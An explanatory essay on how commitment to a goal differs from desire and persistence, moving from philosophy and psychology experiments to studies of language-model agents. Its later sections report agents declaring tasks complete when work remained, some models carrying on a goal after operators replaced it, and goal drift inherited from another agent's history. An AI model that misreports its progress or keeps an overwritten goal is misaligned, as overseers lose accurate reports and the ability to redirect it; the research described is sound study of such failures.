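When someone else sets a goal, people's effort holds up best if they hear a reason for it. People also seem to plan for assigned goals. In the 1987 study, women who were assigned pictures planned their stories about as often as those who chose theirs, though neither group planned much. In Gollwitzer and Brandstätter's second study, if-then plans helped people reach an assigned goal. If plans work only when people are committed to the goal, the people in that second study must have been committed to a goal they were given.

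People concentrate less well on assigned goals than on goals they chose. The women who were assigned pictures had more wandering thoughts than the choosers, even once they knew which set they had. People also perform worse when the order is curt, and Milgram's telephone condition suggests that they may stop pursuing a goal they dislike once no one is supervising them. That was an extreme case, and people might well keep working on an ordinary task like scanning files when the supervisor is absent.

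Work psychologists have mostly measured performance and stated commitment, so it is less clear whether people defend an assigned goal against reconsideration the way they defend their own. Either way, Lena can give up her Lisbon goal by changing her mind, but to give up the goal of scanning 60 files a day, she has to persuade her supervisor, disobey him or leave.

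## What separates commitment from strong desire and from mere persistence?

Lena's supervisor cannot tell from her output whether she is committed to scanning the files, and the goal she chose herself raises the same problem. If she is still working on her Lisbon application in January, she may have decided to go, she may just want to go very much, or she may be carrying on because she once started. Philosophers have mostly tried to distinguish deciding from wanting, while computer scientists have also had to distinguish sensible persistence from stubbornness, because they needed programs that finish their tasks but give up on hopeless ones.

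### Wanting to go and intending to go

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the American philosopher Michael Bratman argued that explaining what people do requires intentions as well as beliefs and desires. He held that an intention is a distinct state of mind because it plays a part in a person's thinking that no desire plays.

Suppose that in October Lena's wish to go to Lisbon has a strength of 10, and so does her wish for the research job. She can't do both, but she can rationally want both. She can still ask herself every morning whether she should go to Lisbon. She doesn't need to look for a flat yet, and she can keep preparing for the job interview. If her wish to go rose to 20, she would be more likely to choose Lisbon, but all of this would still be true until she chose it.

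Deciding changes her position in four ways. It settles whether she is going, so she can give her landlord notice. She will resist reconsidering unless something important changes. She now has problems to solve, such as where to live and how to pay for it. And she can no longer treat the job as a serious option for that year. She may still want it, but she cannot rationally intend to do it while she intends to be in Lisbon. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who built software on Bratman's ideas, emphasise the last two effects in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991), where they write that earlier intentions pose the problems for later deliberation and rule out options that conflict with them.

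A person can intend to do one thing while having a stronger desire for another. On a wet morning in February, Lena may want the job more than she wants Lisbon and still intend to go. An intention can also include a way of getting what one wants. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Tom wants his uncle dead and intends to poison him. On his way to buy the poison, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Tom has got what he wanted, but he has not done what he intended, because his intention included how he would kill his uncle.

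Bratman explains all this by two practical needs. People have little time to think, and they have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. If Lena reopened the question every evening, she would have less time for the forms, and her landlord could not safely let her room to anyone else. Michael, in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, likewise emphasises that commitments make people predictable enough for others to rely on them. Neither saving time nor coordinating requires an intention to be irrevocable. Bratman thought people need good habits of reconsideration, so that they leave most questions closed but reopen them when enough is at stake.

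### Resolutions

Most intentions serve to coordinate a person's plans. The philosopher Richard Holton (not the Holton who led the fishing-net study) describes another kind, called resolutions, which people make because they expect to be tempted later. Lena might resolve to work on her application every Monday evening, knowing that she will probably want to go out instead.

Philosophers traditionally described weakness of will as acting against one's own better judgement. In a 1999 paper, Holton described it instead as giving up a resolution too readily. The difference matters because temptation often changes what people think as well as what they want. By Monday evening, Lena may sincerely believe that one evening off will do no harm. If she then went out, she would be following her judgement, so she would not be weak-willed on the traditional view. On Holton's view she would be, because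 her resolution was meant to withstand this kind of change in judgement.

A resolution therefore works only if Lena doesn't reopen the question on Monday, because by then she would judge the matter differently. Holton does not think this means people should stubbornly keep every resolution. Lena expected to want to go out, so wanting to is not a new reason to reconsider. But if a friend is taken to hospital, she has a reason she did not consider when she made the resolution, and she can reconsider without being weak.

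A person also has to remember a resolution when it is time to act on it. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) gives the example of a dieter who decides to skip dessert at a restaurant, doesn't think about the decision all day and remembers it when she opens the menu, though she needs no such reminder to want dessert.

### When may an agent drop a goal?

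In 1990 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque translated some of Bratman's ideas into logic. They were writing about agents in general, which may be people or programs. (A program "believes" whatever it has stored as true.) Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, specify how an agent is committed to a goal by stating the conditions under which it can drop the goal. Their central idea is the persistent goal. In simplified notation, an agent has *p* as a persistent goal if three things are true:

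1. GOAL(later *p*): the agent has the goal that *p* will be true at some later time.
2. BEL(not *p*): the agent believes that *p* is not true yet.
3. The agent keeps GOAL(later *p*) at least until BEL(*p*) or BEL(never *p*), that is, until it believes that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

If Lena's goal is to spend a year in Lisbon, she can drop it only once she believes that she has done it or that she never can. But she may lose a desire to spend a year there for a trivial reason, or for none.

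The definition is too strict. If Lena's mother fell seriously ill, Lena would have to keep the goal of going to Lisbon because she could still go. Cohen and Levesque called this kind of commitment fanatical and added a version with an escape clause, *q*. In that version, the agent may also drop the goal when it believes that *q* is false. For Lena, *q* might be "my family can manage without me".

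The escape clause makes the definition realistic but also easy to satisfy. If *q* is "Lisbon is the best option I have", Lena could drop Lisbon whenever something slightly better came along, and her persistent goal would hardly differ from a strong desire. How committed she is therefore depends on what she would accept as a reason to stop. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) describes an intermediate case, a "utilitarian intention", which an agent keeps as long as its utility stays above a set level. If Lena's level were 5, she would keep her intention if Lisbon's value fell from 8 to 6, but drop it if the value fell to 4. This is similar to the threshold that would reconcile the rat, fishing and action-crisis studies.

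In another 1991 paper, Rao and Georgeff distinguished three strategies. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also stops when it believes that success is impossible, much as in Cohen and Levesque's definition. An open-minded agent also stops when it no longer has the underlying goal.

But an agent can follow any of these rules for keeping its goal and still be useless. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (Van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot called Bobby, adapted from Cohen and Levesque. The first version sets off to buy beer, abandons the errand when someone tells it to clean, and abandons the cleaning when someone else wants a car cleared of snow. The manufacturer then makes a version that keeps its goals but leaves every task until the last moment, so when an open bridge delays it, it finds the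 shop closed. A third version schedules its tasks but cannot move them, so three hours of cleaning at noon make it miss the shopping at two.

The second Bobby literally meets the definition, since it gives up dinner only when dinner has become impossible. But it doesn't meet Bratman's requirement that an intention should make the agent work out the means in good time. Van Zee and colleagues add that an agent has to keep track of the assumptions its plans rest on. If Bobby plans to cook because friends are coming, and the friends cancel, it should drop both the cooking and the shopping it planned for the meal.

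### Bold and cautious programs

How often an agent should reconsider is partly an empirical question. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff investigated it in 1991 with a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles, where a program scored points by reaching holes that appeared and later vanished. They compared "bold" programs, which carried out a whole plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" ones, which reconsidered after every step. Planning took time, and the grid kept changing while the program stood still to plan.

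Suppose, for illustration, that a hole is 10 steps away, each step takes one unit of time and making a plan takes two. If nothing changes on the way, a bold program that plans once arrives after 12 units, and a cautious one that plans before every step arrives after 30. But if the hole disappears after the first step, the bold program walks nine more steps to an empty square, while the cautious one changes course before its next step.

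Kinny and Georgeff found this trade-off in their simulations. Bold programs did better when the grid changed slowly, and cautious ones did better when it changed fast. Other researchers later replicated and extended the experiments and again found that the value of ignoring new options depends on the environment.

Ideally, a program would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan, but the only way to find that out is to reconsider. The next best option is to watch for warning signs that are easy to detect. Kinny and Georgeff also tried programs that reconsidered after particular events, such as the disappearance of the target hole, and these did better than purely bold ones. Similarly, Lena should mostly be bold, because her options change slowly and thinking them through takes whole evenings, but a rejection from the enrolment office is a good reason to think again.

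These results support Bratman's claim that a limited agent can gain from sticking to its plans, but they don't show that people stick to theirs for this reason. The programs also had to stop moving to deliberate, whereas Lena can wonder about the research job while she brushes her teeth.

### People and planners on a grid

Researchers can find out what commitment adds in people by comparing them with a program that has none. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Intention beyond desire*, using a computer game on a 15-by-15 grid. Players moved a hungry figure to either of two restaurants in as few steps as possible. The instructions didn't mention intentions or commitment.

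The program, a standard planner known as a Markov decision process, calculates how much future reward to expect after each possible move and then chooses by this rule:

probability of a move ∝ exp(β × expected value of the move)

β determines how reliably the planner picks the better move. At β = 2.5, the planner is about 12 times as likely to pick a move as one worth one unit less. It is equally likely to pick either of two moves with the same value. The rule uses the figure's current position, but not the path it took or which restaurant it had been approaching.

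In the first experiment, 50 students played ten rounds, knowing that at each step there was a 10 per cent chance that the figure would drift to a neighbouring square. In the last round, as soon as a player stepped towards one restaurant and away from the other, the researchers made the figure drift one square the opposite way. The restaurant the player had approached was now two steps farther away than the other one. Even so, 70 per cent of the players continued to it. The planner did so in none of 50 runs.

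In the next experiments, players came to a crossroads with two equally short paths. One led to a single restaurant, while the other kept both within reach. The last experiment resembled Pac-Man. Whenever a player ate one of the two dots on the screen, a new one appeared somewhere else. The planner had no consistent preference in either game, but people did.

| Choice | People | Planner |
|---|---|---|
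| Continue to the first restaurant, now two steps farther away | 70% | 0% |
| Take the path to a single restaurant, crossroads at the start (online) | 34% | No preference |
| Take the path to a single restaurant, crossroads after four steps (online) | 64% | No preference |
| Go for the old dot when both are equally far | About 57% | No preference |

Unlike the planner, people stuck to a destination after it had become the worse choice (goal perseverance), gave up a free option after a few steps (self-binding), and favoured a dot that had already been present while they went for another (temporal leap), to use Cheng and colleagues' terms.

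Perseverance alone is weak evidence of commitment. Cheng and colleagues point out that a program that picked a restaurant at random and never changed course would also persevere. The mistake also added only two steps to a player's route. In the Pac-Man game, where the extra distance varied, people went for an old dot that was five steps farther away only 17 per cent of the time. They went for a new dot at the same disadvantage even less often, 4 per cent of the time, but the 17 per cent figure shows that people usually abandon a plan when keeping to it takes enough extra effort.

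Players may also have preferred the old dot out of simple inertia, since they had had longer to look at it and plan a route. But *The development of commitment*, by Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, reports that six-year-olds stuck to a goal in this way and five-year-olds did not. Children with better control of their attention did so more. If inertia were the whole explanation, the five-year-olds should have stuck to the goal too.

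The crossroads results are the most informative. A program that merely kept its target would take either path, because both reach the target equally fast. When the crossroads came at the start, people preferred the path that kept both restaurants available, but after four steps they preferred the path that left only one. The preference disappeared in a control group where the restaurants were shifted slightly so that neither path ruled one out. Much as in the Rubicon model, people seem to have kept their options open before deciding and closed them afterwards. It is less clear that they meant to bind themselves, because someone who had chosen the restaurant on the right may just have taken the path that looked more like going right.

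Cheng and colleagues consider two explanations for these habits. Sticking to a plan may save thinking, which fits Tileworld, but replanning a short walk across an empty grid takes hardly any thought. A steady course may also make a person's intentions clearer to others. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment* by repeating the first experiment with new groups of 50. When people played alone in a private room, 56 per cent persevered, compared with 86 per cent when a second person sat behind them reading a book. When another person played on the same grid, 92 per cent persevered, as did 88 per cent when people thought they were playing alongside another person but the planner actually controlled the other figure.

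The bystander had no restaurant to go to, so players had nothing to coordinate with her. They may have felt that changing course in front of her would look indecisive. This supports the social explanation, though more than half of the players persevered when alone.

Not everyone looks for intention in departures from the best route. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, treat nearly optimal behaviour as evidence of it. They want to know, for instance, whether a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian was acting so as to hit her. They calculate

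(actual probability − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

If the car could have made the collision anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent likely, and its driving made it 70 per cent likely, the score is (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. The planner on the grid would score close to 1 for reaching a restaurant. So the measure detects what an agent is aiming at, but not whether the agent would stay with that aim if a better one appeared, which is what makes an intention a commitment in Bratman's sense.

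### Six tests

The philosophy, software and psychology together suggest six signs that a person or program has become committed to a goal, but each sign can also appear without any commitment.

| Test | In Lena's case | What could pass without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation closes | She stops asking whether to go | Habit: a commuter who takes the same train every day without thinking about it |
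| Attention shifts to means | She thinks about flats and forms | External constraint: a prisoner who plans his day around a timetable he did not choose |
| Better offers lose force | A slightly better job does not tempt her | Inertia: a saver who never moves his money to an account with a higher rate |
| A blocked route leads to another route | She phones the coordinator when the office rejects her papers | Constant recalculation: a satnav |
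| The goal is dropped for the right reasons | She stops when she has been, when she can't go or when her reason for going has disappeared | A fixed rule: a program that stops downloading when the file is complete or no longer exists |
| Giving it up has a cost | She would have to undo her plans, and she would mind | External constraint: a phone customer who would have to pay a cancellation fee |

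The first test has good support from the 1987 thought reports, in which deliberation fell sharply after a choice. It is useful only over a long enough period. Grünbaum, in *Memory and Commitment to Do*, describes someone who stops for lunch while assembling a piece of furniture and later resumes without deciding again whether to build it. Lena would pass if she could put the forms aside for a week and then return to them without deciding again. The evidence for a shift towards means is weaker, since the women in the 1987 study hardly planned at all. The fishing-net study supports the third test, although better offers lost their influence only gradually.

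A blocked route makes habit especially easy to recognise. The man who keeps pressing the lift button for his old floor is persistent, but if the lift broke down, his habit would not make him take the stairs. A committed person should also keep as much of her old plan as she can, because she and others have already arranged things around it. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) cites experiments by Fox and colleagues on planning programs whose plans had been disrupted. Programs that repaired the old plan changed 8.9 per cent of its first-step actions, while programs that kept the same goal but planned again from scratch changed 66.0 per cent.

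No single test is enough, because habit, inertia, constraint and recalculation each pass some tests and fail others. A habit passes the first and third tests but tends to fail when the route is blocked or the goal loses its value. The grid planner easily finds a new route, but it compares both restaurants again at every step and switches whenever the other becomes the better option. External constraint is the hardest to recognise from outside. Ulysses's ship keeps its course past the Sirens as if he were holding to a decision, but he is tied to the mast and begging his crew to release him.

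People can also meet these tests to different degrees. Students often wish they were doing something else, and people in an action crisis start to weigh costs and benefits again, yet many of them still have their goal months later. Lena may therefore have been committed even if she fails the first test for an evening.

An observer would have to change Lena's situation and see what she did to tell commitment from behaviour that only looks like it. Suppose she has paid a deposit on a flat in Lisbon. If the landlord offered to refund it and she continued her application, the deposit was not her reason for continuing. Suppose her university then announced that the year would no longer count towards her degree, which was her main reason for going. If she was committed, she should reconsider, whereas if she was acting from inertia, she would keep filling in the forms.

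## Do language-model agents hold on to the goals they are given?

Researchers can change an AI agent's situation much more easily than they could change Lena's. They can run the same agent through the same task hundreds of times, rewrite its instructions halfway through, or replace its record of what it has done with another agent's.

A language-model agent is an AI system in which a language model pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reading the results. The operator writes down the goal, often in a system prompt, which is a set of instructions at the start of the text the model reads. The agent's replies and the tool results follow, and the model works from this whole text, called its context, at every step. A new conversation starts with a new context, which contains nothing from the old one unless the software has stored it and puts it back.

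The model acts on the instruction because of its training. Developers first train a model to predict human writing, then to follow instructions and complete tasks. An agent that seems to hold on to a goal may therefore be continuing a pattern already in its context, imitating what people do in similar texts, or doing what its training rewarded, which is usually finishing the task.

### A fund manager under pressure

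In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models from 2024 in charge of an imaginary investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agent had to hold different shares depending on its goal. For 30 simulated quarters, it traded while receiving news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order it to change goals. An agent with the emissions goal, for instance, heard from clients who were unhappy with their returns.

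Arike and colleagues measured goal drift, an agent's departure from its original goal, by comparing each run with one that had no messages pressuring the agent. An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into shares that fit its goal without pressure, and 60 per cent with it, would have a drift score of 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. When the system prompt only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal and between 0.51 and 0.93 with the profit goal. When the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", drift fell significantly for every model and both goals.

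The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. Much of this drift may therefore come from training that conflicted with the instruction, and it doesn't show that the agents had lost track of their goal. A human manager might also give in to pensioners who need the money.

A harder test required agents to set their main goal aside and come back to it. They first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then switch to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought after the switch, even when the first phase had lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Agents were more likely to keep old polluting shares than to buy new ones, although the instructions told them to sell.

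One possible reason is that the instruction was by then far back in the text. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler of the same length, made of a single repeated token. All the agents except Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still failed to sell, drifted much less, so distance alone explains little. They then kept the first phase but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy what they appear to have done before. But an agent that copies gibberish cannot use the trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing any other goal. Most of the correlations with drift in the original task were also not significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

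### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Newer models resist the pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-quarter test with a more explicit prompt on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the newer models drifted, apart from minor fluctuations.

Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and had each newer model take over for ten more. The system prompt still gave the original goal of maximising profits. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which had drifted on its own, continued in GPT-4o mini's direction. Versions that write out their reasoning before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

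This is the clearest evidence that text in the context can pull an agent away from its goal, because only the history had changed, while the model and the instruction stayed the same. But an agent that took over also inherited a portfolio of the wrong shares, which counted towards its drift score until it sold them. In a related test, agents put all their new money into the right shares but kept the old ones. The instruction may have been unclear to some of them. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt specified that the goal applied to shares the fund already held.

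The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, where the goal was to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. They ran each test only five to ten times, so small differences between models mean little.

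### When the instruction changes

An agent attached to its goal might resist a new one. Menon and colleagues had each model maximise profits for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on making profits, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched.

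The original instruction cannot have kept Qwen and Claude pursuing profits, because the researchers had overwritten it. By then the context held an instruction to cut emissions, followed by 15 quarters in which the agent had pursued profits. The cause may have been this record of their own behaviour or the arguments for profits in the messages they received during the second phase, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

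The models also differed when two instructions openly conflicted. Menon and colleagues put the profit goal in the system prompt and then sent a user message asking for lower emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models consistently followed the user. Developers train models both to prioritize system prompts and to help users, so either response could come from training. If a colleague asked Lena to scan different files and she did, her supervisor would face a similar uncertainty.

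### When a better option appears

In the fishing-net game, people stuck with octopus, crab or fish for longer than they should have. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) turned the game into text for *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* and had five models play it 40 times each. They measured persistence bias as the original study did, so an unbiased player would score zero.

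| Player | Persistence bias | Nets filled | Took the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it hardly ever switched. It kept to one animal for all 300 turns in 30 of its 40 games, and switched once in each of the other ten. The order of the offers changed from turn to turn, so it was not just picking the first one listed. Centaur, which its developers trained on data from psychology experiments, switched too often and frequently gave answers that were not among the options.

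The models showed no common tendency. Gemini and Qwen had a bias close to the human one, but Qwen filled fewer nets, possibly because it was somewhat worse than people at picking the best alternative when it switched. Molinaro and colleagues point out that the human data were public, so Gemini may have trained on them. If it did, its resemblance to people could be direct imitation.

The study also doesn't rule out that the models were copying their earlier choices. On every turn the model saw a list of those choices, and a long run of "octopus" may make another "octopus" more likely whatever the offers are. In the main experiment, a game about brewing potions, Molinaro and colleagues shortened the list to as few as 12 of the 188 trials, and the models' choice of goals hardly changed, but 12 trials may still be enough to set a pattern. When a later model, GPT-5.4, played the potion game through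 a website, it chose the same potion as on the previous trial 84 per cent of the time, although it got the recipe right on only 27 per cent of trials.

Holton and colleagues found that people's bias grew as the net filled. Molinaro and colleagues report only each model's overall bias, so their results don't show whether progress towards a goal makes a model less likely to abandon it.

### Sunk costs

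In a classic 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked people to divide research money between two divisions of a company. They gave more to a failing division if they had chosen to fund it themselves. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave the same task to OpenAI's o4-mini. The table shows how much of a second budget of $20 million the model gave to the division that had received the first.

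| Who made the first investment | Division did well | Division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.4m | $4.7m |
| A predecessor | $14.2m | $5.2m |

o4-mini moved money away from failure, and did so slightly more when it had made the first investment itself. Staw found the opposite in people, so the model was not simply reproducing the human pattern. In 500 trials as an adviser, it never endorsed a vice-president's plan to put more money into a failing division.

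Barkett and colleagues report two exceptions, but the evidence for both is weak. In the first, two copies of the model backed a failing division in 99.2 per cent of trials when they deliberated as equals, compared with 46.2 per cent when one was in charge. However, the average shares reported for the two groups, 0.46 and 0.99, should give about 0.73 overall, not the 0.49 that the paper reports. In the second, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for twenty years, and it gave that division 69 per cent of the money. There was no control group, and the prompt was close to an instruction to imitate a stubborn executive. The executive also owned stock options tied to the division, which gave him a selfish reason to support it.

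Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested imitation more directly, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Some prompts named the psychological effect under study, and others presented the same task as routine work. When the other members of a group all gave an obviously wrong answer, the model never went along with them in the routine version, but did so 83 per cent of the time when told that the task was a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In twelve sunk-cost conditions, money already spent changed the share of decisions to continue by at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 in people. However, the model was told outright that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was cheaper, which made the right answer easy to find.

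Counting decisions can also miss a small effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that in all 2,000 trials Jev, a model built for making decisions, declined to invest. But the probability it assigned to investing rose from 1 per cent to between 6 and 7 per cent when the scenario mentioned earlier spending. An edited version of the scenario produced a larger rise, from zero to about 9 per cent, so Jev was probably not just recalling the published wording. It could still have been imitating how people write about such decisions.

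These are all single decisions about imaginary money. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied agents that appeared to have already put effort into a task. The agents searched a small collection of invented documents to answer a question, such as which organisation a certain curator had founded. Xiao and Yu first gave some agents a fabricated record of ten searches that followed a false trail, others a record of equal length about irrelevant documents, and a third group no record. Each agent could then take 12 actions, each either a search or the opening of a document, and Xiao and Yu recorded whether it ever moved to the productive trail.

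Qwen3-Next switched in every trial without a record, in 87 per cent of trials with the irrelevant record, and in 23.5 per cent with the false trail. Seven of the other eight models also switched less after the false trail than after the irrelevant record, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. Context length therefore can't fully explain the reduced switching.

But a sunk cost should matter more to the agent that incurred it. Xiao and Yu described the same ten searches to some agents as their own work and to others as a previous assistant's notes, and found no significant difference in any model. Qwen switched slightly less often when the work was someone else's. The content of the record, rather than any investment of their own, seems to have held the agents back, which again points to text in the context. Obedience may also have contributed, since the prompt asked agents to continue the investigation,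 and an agent on a false trail could read that as a request to stay on it.

### Carrying on when a task is blocked

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software bugs to fix and created obstacles, many of which the agent could not remove, such as files it had no permission to edit. For each run, they identified the step at which the agent had enough information to identify the obstacle. Agents reached this point after between seven and eight steps on average, out of a maximum of 80. When the obstacle could be removed only with outside help, agents reached it in 98.6 per cent of runs. In about a third of runs, they still continued until they hit the limit, roughly 70 steps later.

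Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that hit the limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent. Agents could already stop by submitting their work as unverified, but the tool made stopping explicitly acceptable.

Chen and colleagues blame over-persistence on training for task completion. The tool's effect fits this explanation, but they did not compare models with and without such training. Ordinary instruction-following would explain the effect about as well, because an agent told to fix a bug keeps trying, and one allowed to hand the task over does so. In October 2026, OpenAI suggested that over-persistence might explain some misconduct by its agents, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

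Other studies also find agents better at acting than at holding back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version in which the agent should act and one in which it should refrain. The models were right 21 percentage points more often when they should have acted than when they should have refrained, and on average they got both versions right in only 46 per cent of pairs. Noticing a problem is apparently not enough to make agents stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that even after judging a source's results useless five times, agents rarely stopped searching to give an answer.

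Some of this persistence is just repetition. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that make a tool call, see it fail and make the same call again. Forbidding repetition in the system prompt lowered the rate by 17 percentage points, but with only 24 tasks the true effect could be anything from a fall of 44 points to a rise of 12. Deleting the failed call from the record doesn't solve the problem either, because it restores the exact context that led to the call. The paper recommends removing the failed call and also changing the rest of the context. This remedy fits the copying explanation well, and would make little sense if the models were repeating the call out of determination.

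*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes one model that, in 55 per cent of its runs, reused a plan that had already failed. Another did so in under 4 per cent and tended to give up instead. In one run, an agent announced that it was giving up, then repeated the announcement word for word on the next turn. An observer who counted only repeated actions would have scored this as persistence.

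### Stopping too soon

Agents also stop before they have finished. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that handle a patient's case over up to 150 actions. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71 per cent ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and 21 per cent because it ran out of actions. Nearly all the agents that stopped early had done some of the work, and agents often reported that the case was complete when it was not.

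These agents may not have abandoned their goal. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent may drop a goal it believes it has achieved, so an agent that wrongly thinks a case is closed would be following that rule. Training that rewards answers that look complete could also produce this behaviour. The figures don't distinguish a mistaken belief from a habit of declaring success.

How agents stop varies greatly from model to model. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked agents to write 104 whole software projects. Qwen3-Thinking prematurely declared itself finished in 49 per cent of them. GPT-5 ended 84.5 per cent without declaring itself finished, often because it had paused to ask whether it should proceed. Claude Sonnet 4 did each of these things in at most 2 per cent of tasks. GPT-5's pauses would be sensible with a user present, but they look like a lack of persistence in a test where nobody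 replies.

The same kind of system can work on a blocked task for 70 useless steps and also leave a feasible task half done. Training agents to complete tasks could explain both results, if they learn to continue until they can report success and to report it as soon as the claim is plausible. This explanation needs a direct test because it fits opposite results so easily, and none of these studies varied the training.

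Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found a related weakness in much newer models. On research tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, the models tended to rely on their first attempt. They may have settled on an approach too early or judged the first result good enough, and their output alone cannot show which.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

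Researchers can sometimes look inside a model to see when it selects something. In 2025 Anthropic traced the concepts active in its model Claude as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Claude was already representing rhyming words, including "rabbit", at the line break, and it then wrote a second line that led up to "rabbit".

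Anthropic's researchers also intervened at the line break. When they suppressed the concept "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The early selection therefore shaped the words that came before the rhyme. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between brain activity and persistence, because the researchers changed the selection directly and observed the effect on the line.

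A model can learn to look ahead like this from training on human writing alone. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one of the researchers gives a smaller example. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, a model has to predict "astronomer" before it can choose "an" over "a", so some planning helps it predict the next word well. The rhyme experiment shows that such plans exist and have effects, but not that the model would hold on to one, because the researchers took "rabbit" away and did not test whether the model would keep it when offered a better word.

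Similarly, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may already have settled on the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short at various points and made the model answer at once. They also compared its answers with and without any written reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on easy school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems. So the model could mostly reach the same science answers without writing out the steps, but it usually needed them for algebra.

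However, an answer that is available early is not necessarily fixed. Luo and colleagues could say that a rat had made up its mind because later clicks stopped affecting its choice. Lanham and colleagues tested whether removing reasoning or inserting mistakes into it changed the answer, but they did not look for a point after which new evidence stopped affecting the answer.

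## Does following an instruction amount to being committed?

Suppose the archive where Lena works also runs a language-model agent. Her supervisor instructs it to write a catalogue entry for every file she scans, and it works through them one by one. Both now have an assigned goal. If the supervisor cancelled Lena's goal, he could see whether she minded, but it is less clear what he should look for in the agent. It may only be carrying out an order, or it may be committed in every respect that affects its behaviour. Its training may have committed it to obeying instructions before it received any, or it may only be playing the part of a committed cataloguer.

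### An order it never weighed

One argument against calling the agent committed is that, in the Rubicon model, commitment ends a period of deliberation, and the agent never considered whether the files were worth cataloguing. Two others are that a new message can replace the goal and that the agent loses nothing when it no longer has the goal.

People also take on tasks without weighing them, as Langer found in her copying machine study, so the missing deliberation matters less than it seems to. Ferreira (2026) describes the gap more precisely in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, where current agents work out what to do and how to do it once they have a task, but don't settle whether to do anything at all by doing so. Lena settled that question when she decided on Lisbon.

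Ferreira calls an agent "delegated" if someone holds a mandate over it that they can revoke, and "autonomous" if nobody does, regardless of where its goals came from. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, while a coding agent working for a developer is delegated. The archive's agent is delegated, but so is Lena, in effect, because her supervisor can cancel her target. A person can be committed to a task even if someone else can revoke it.

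A new message also doesn't always replace the goal. Some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested kept to the old goal, though perhaps only because of their own record. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a LessWrong post, similarly reports that models often preferred to keep an identity from their system prompt, even a self-contradictory one, when offered a coherent replacement. The preference was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. So a model can, to some extent, keep to a goal or identity that it was given and didn't choose.

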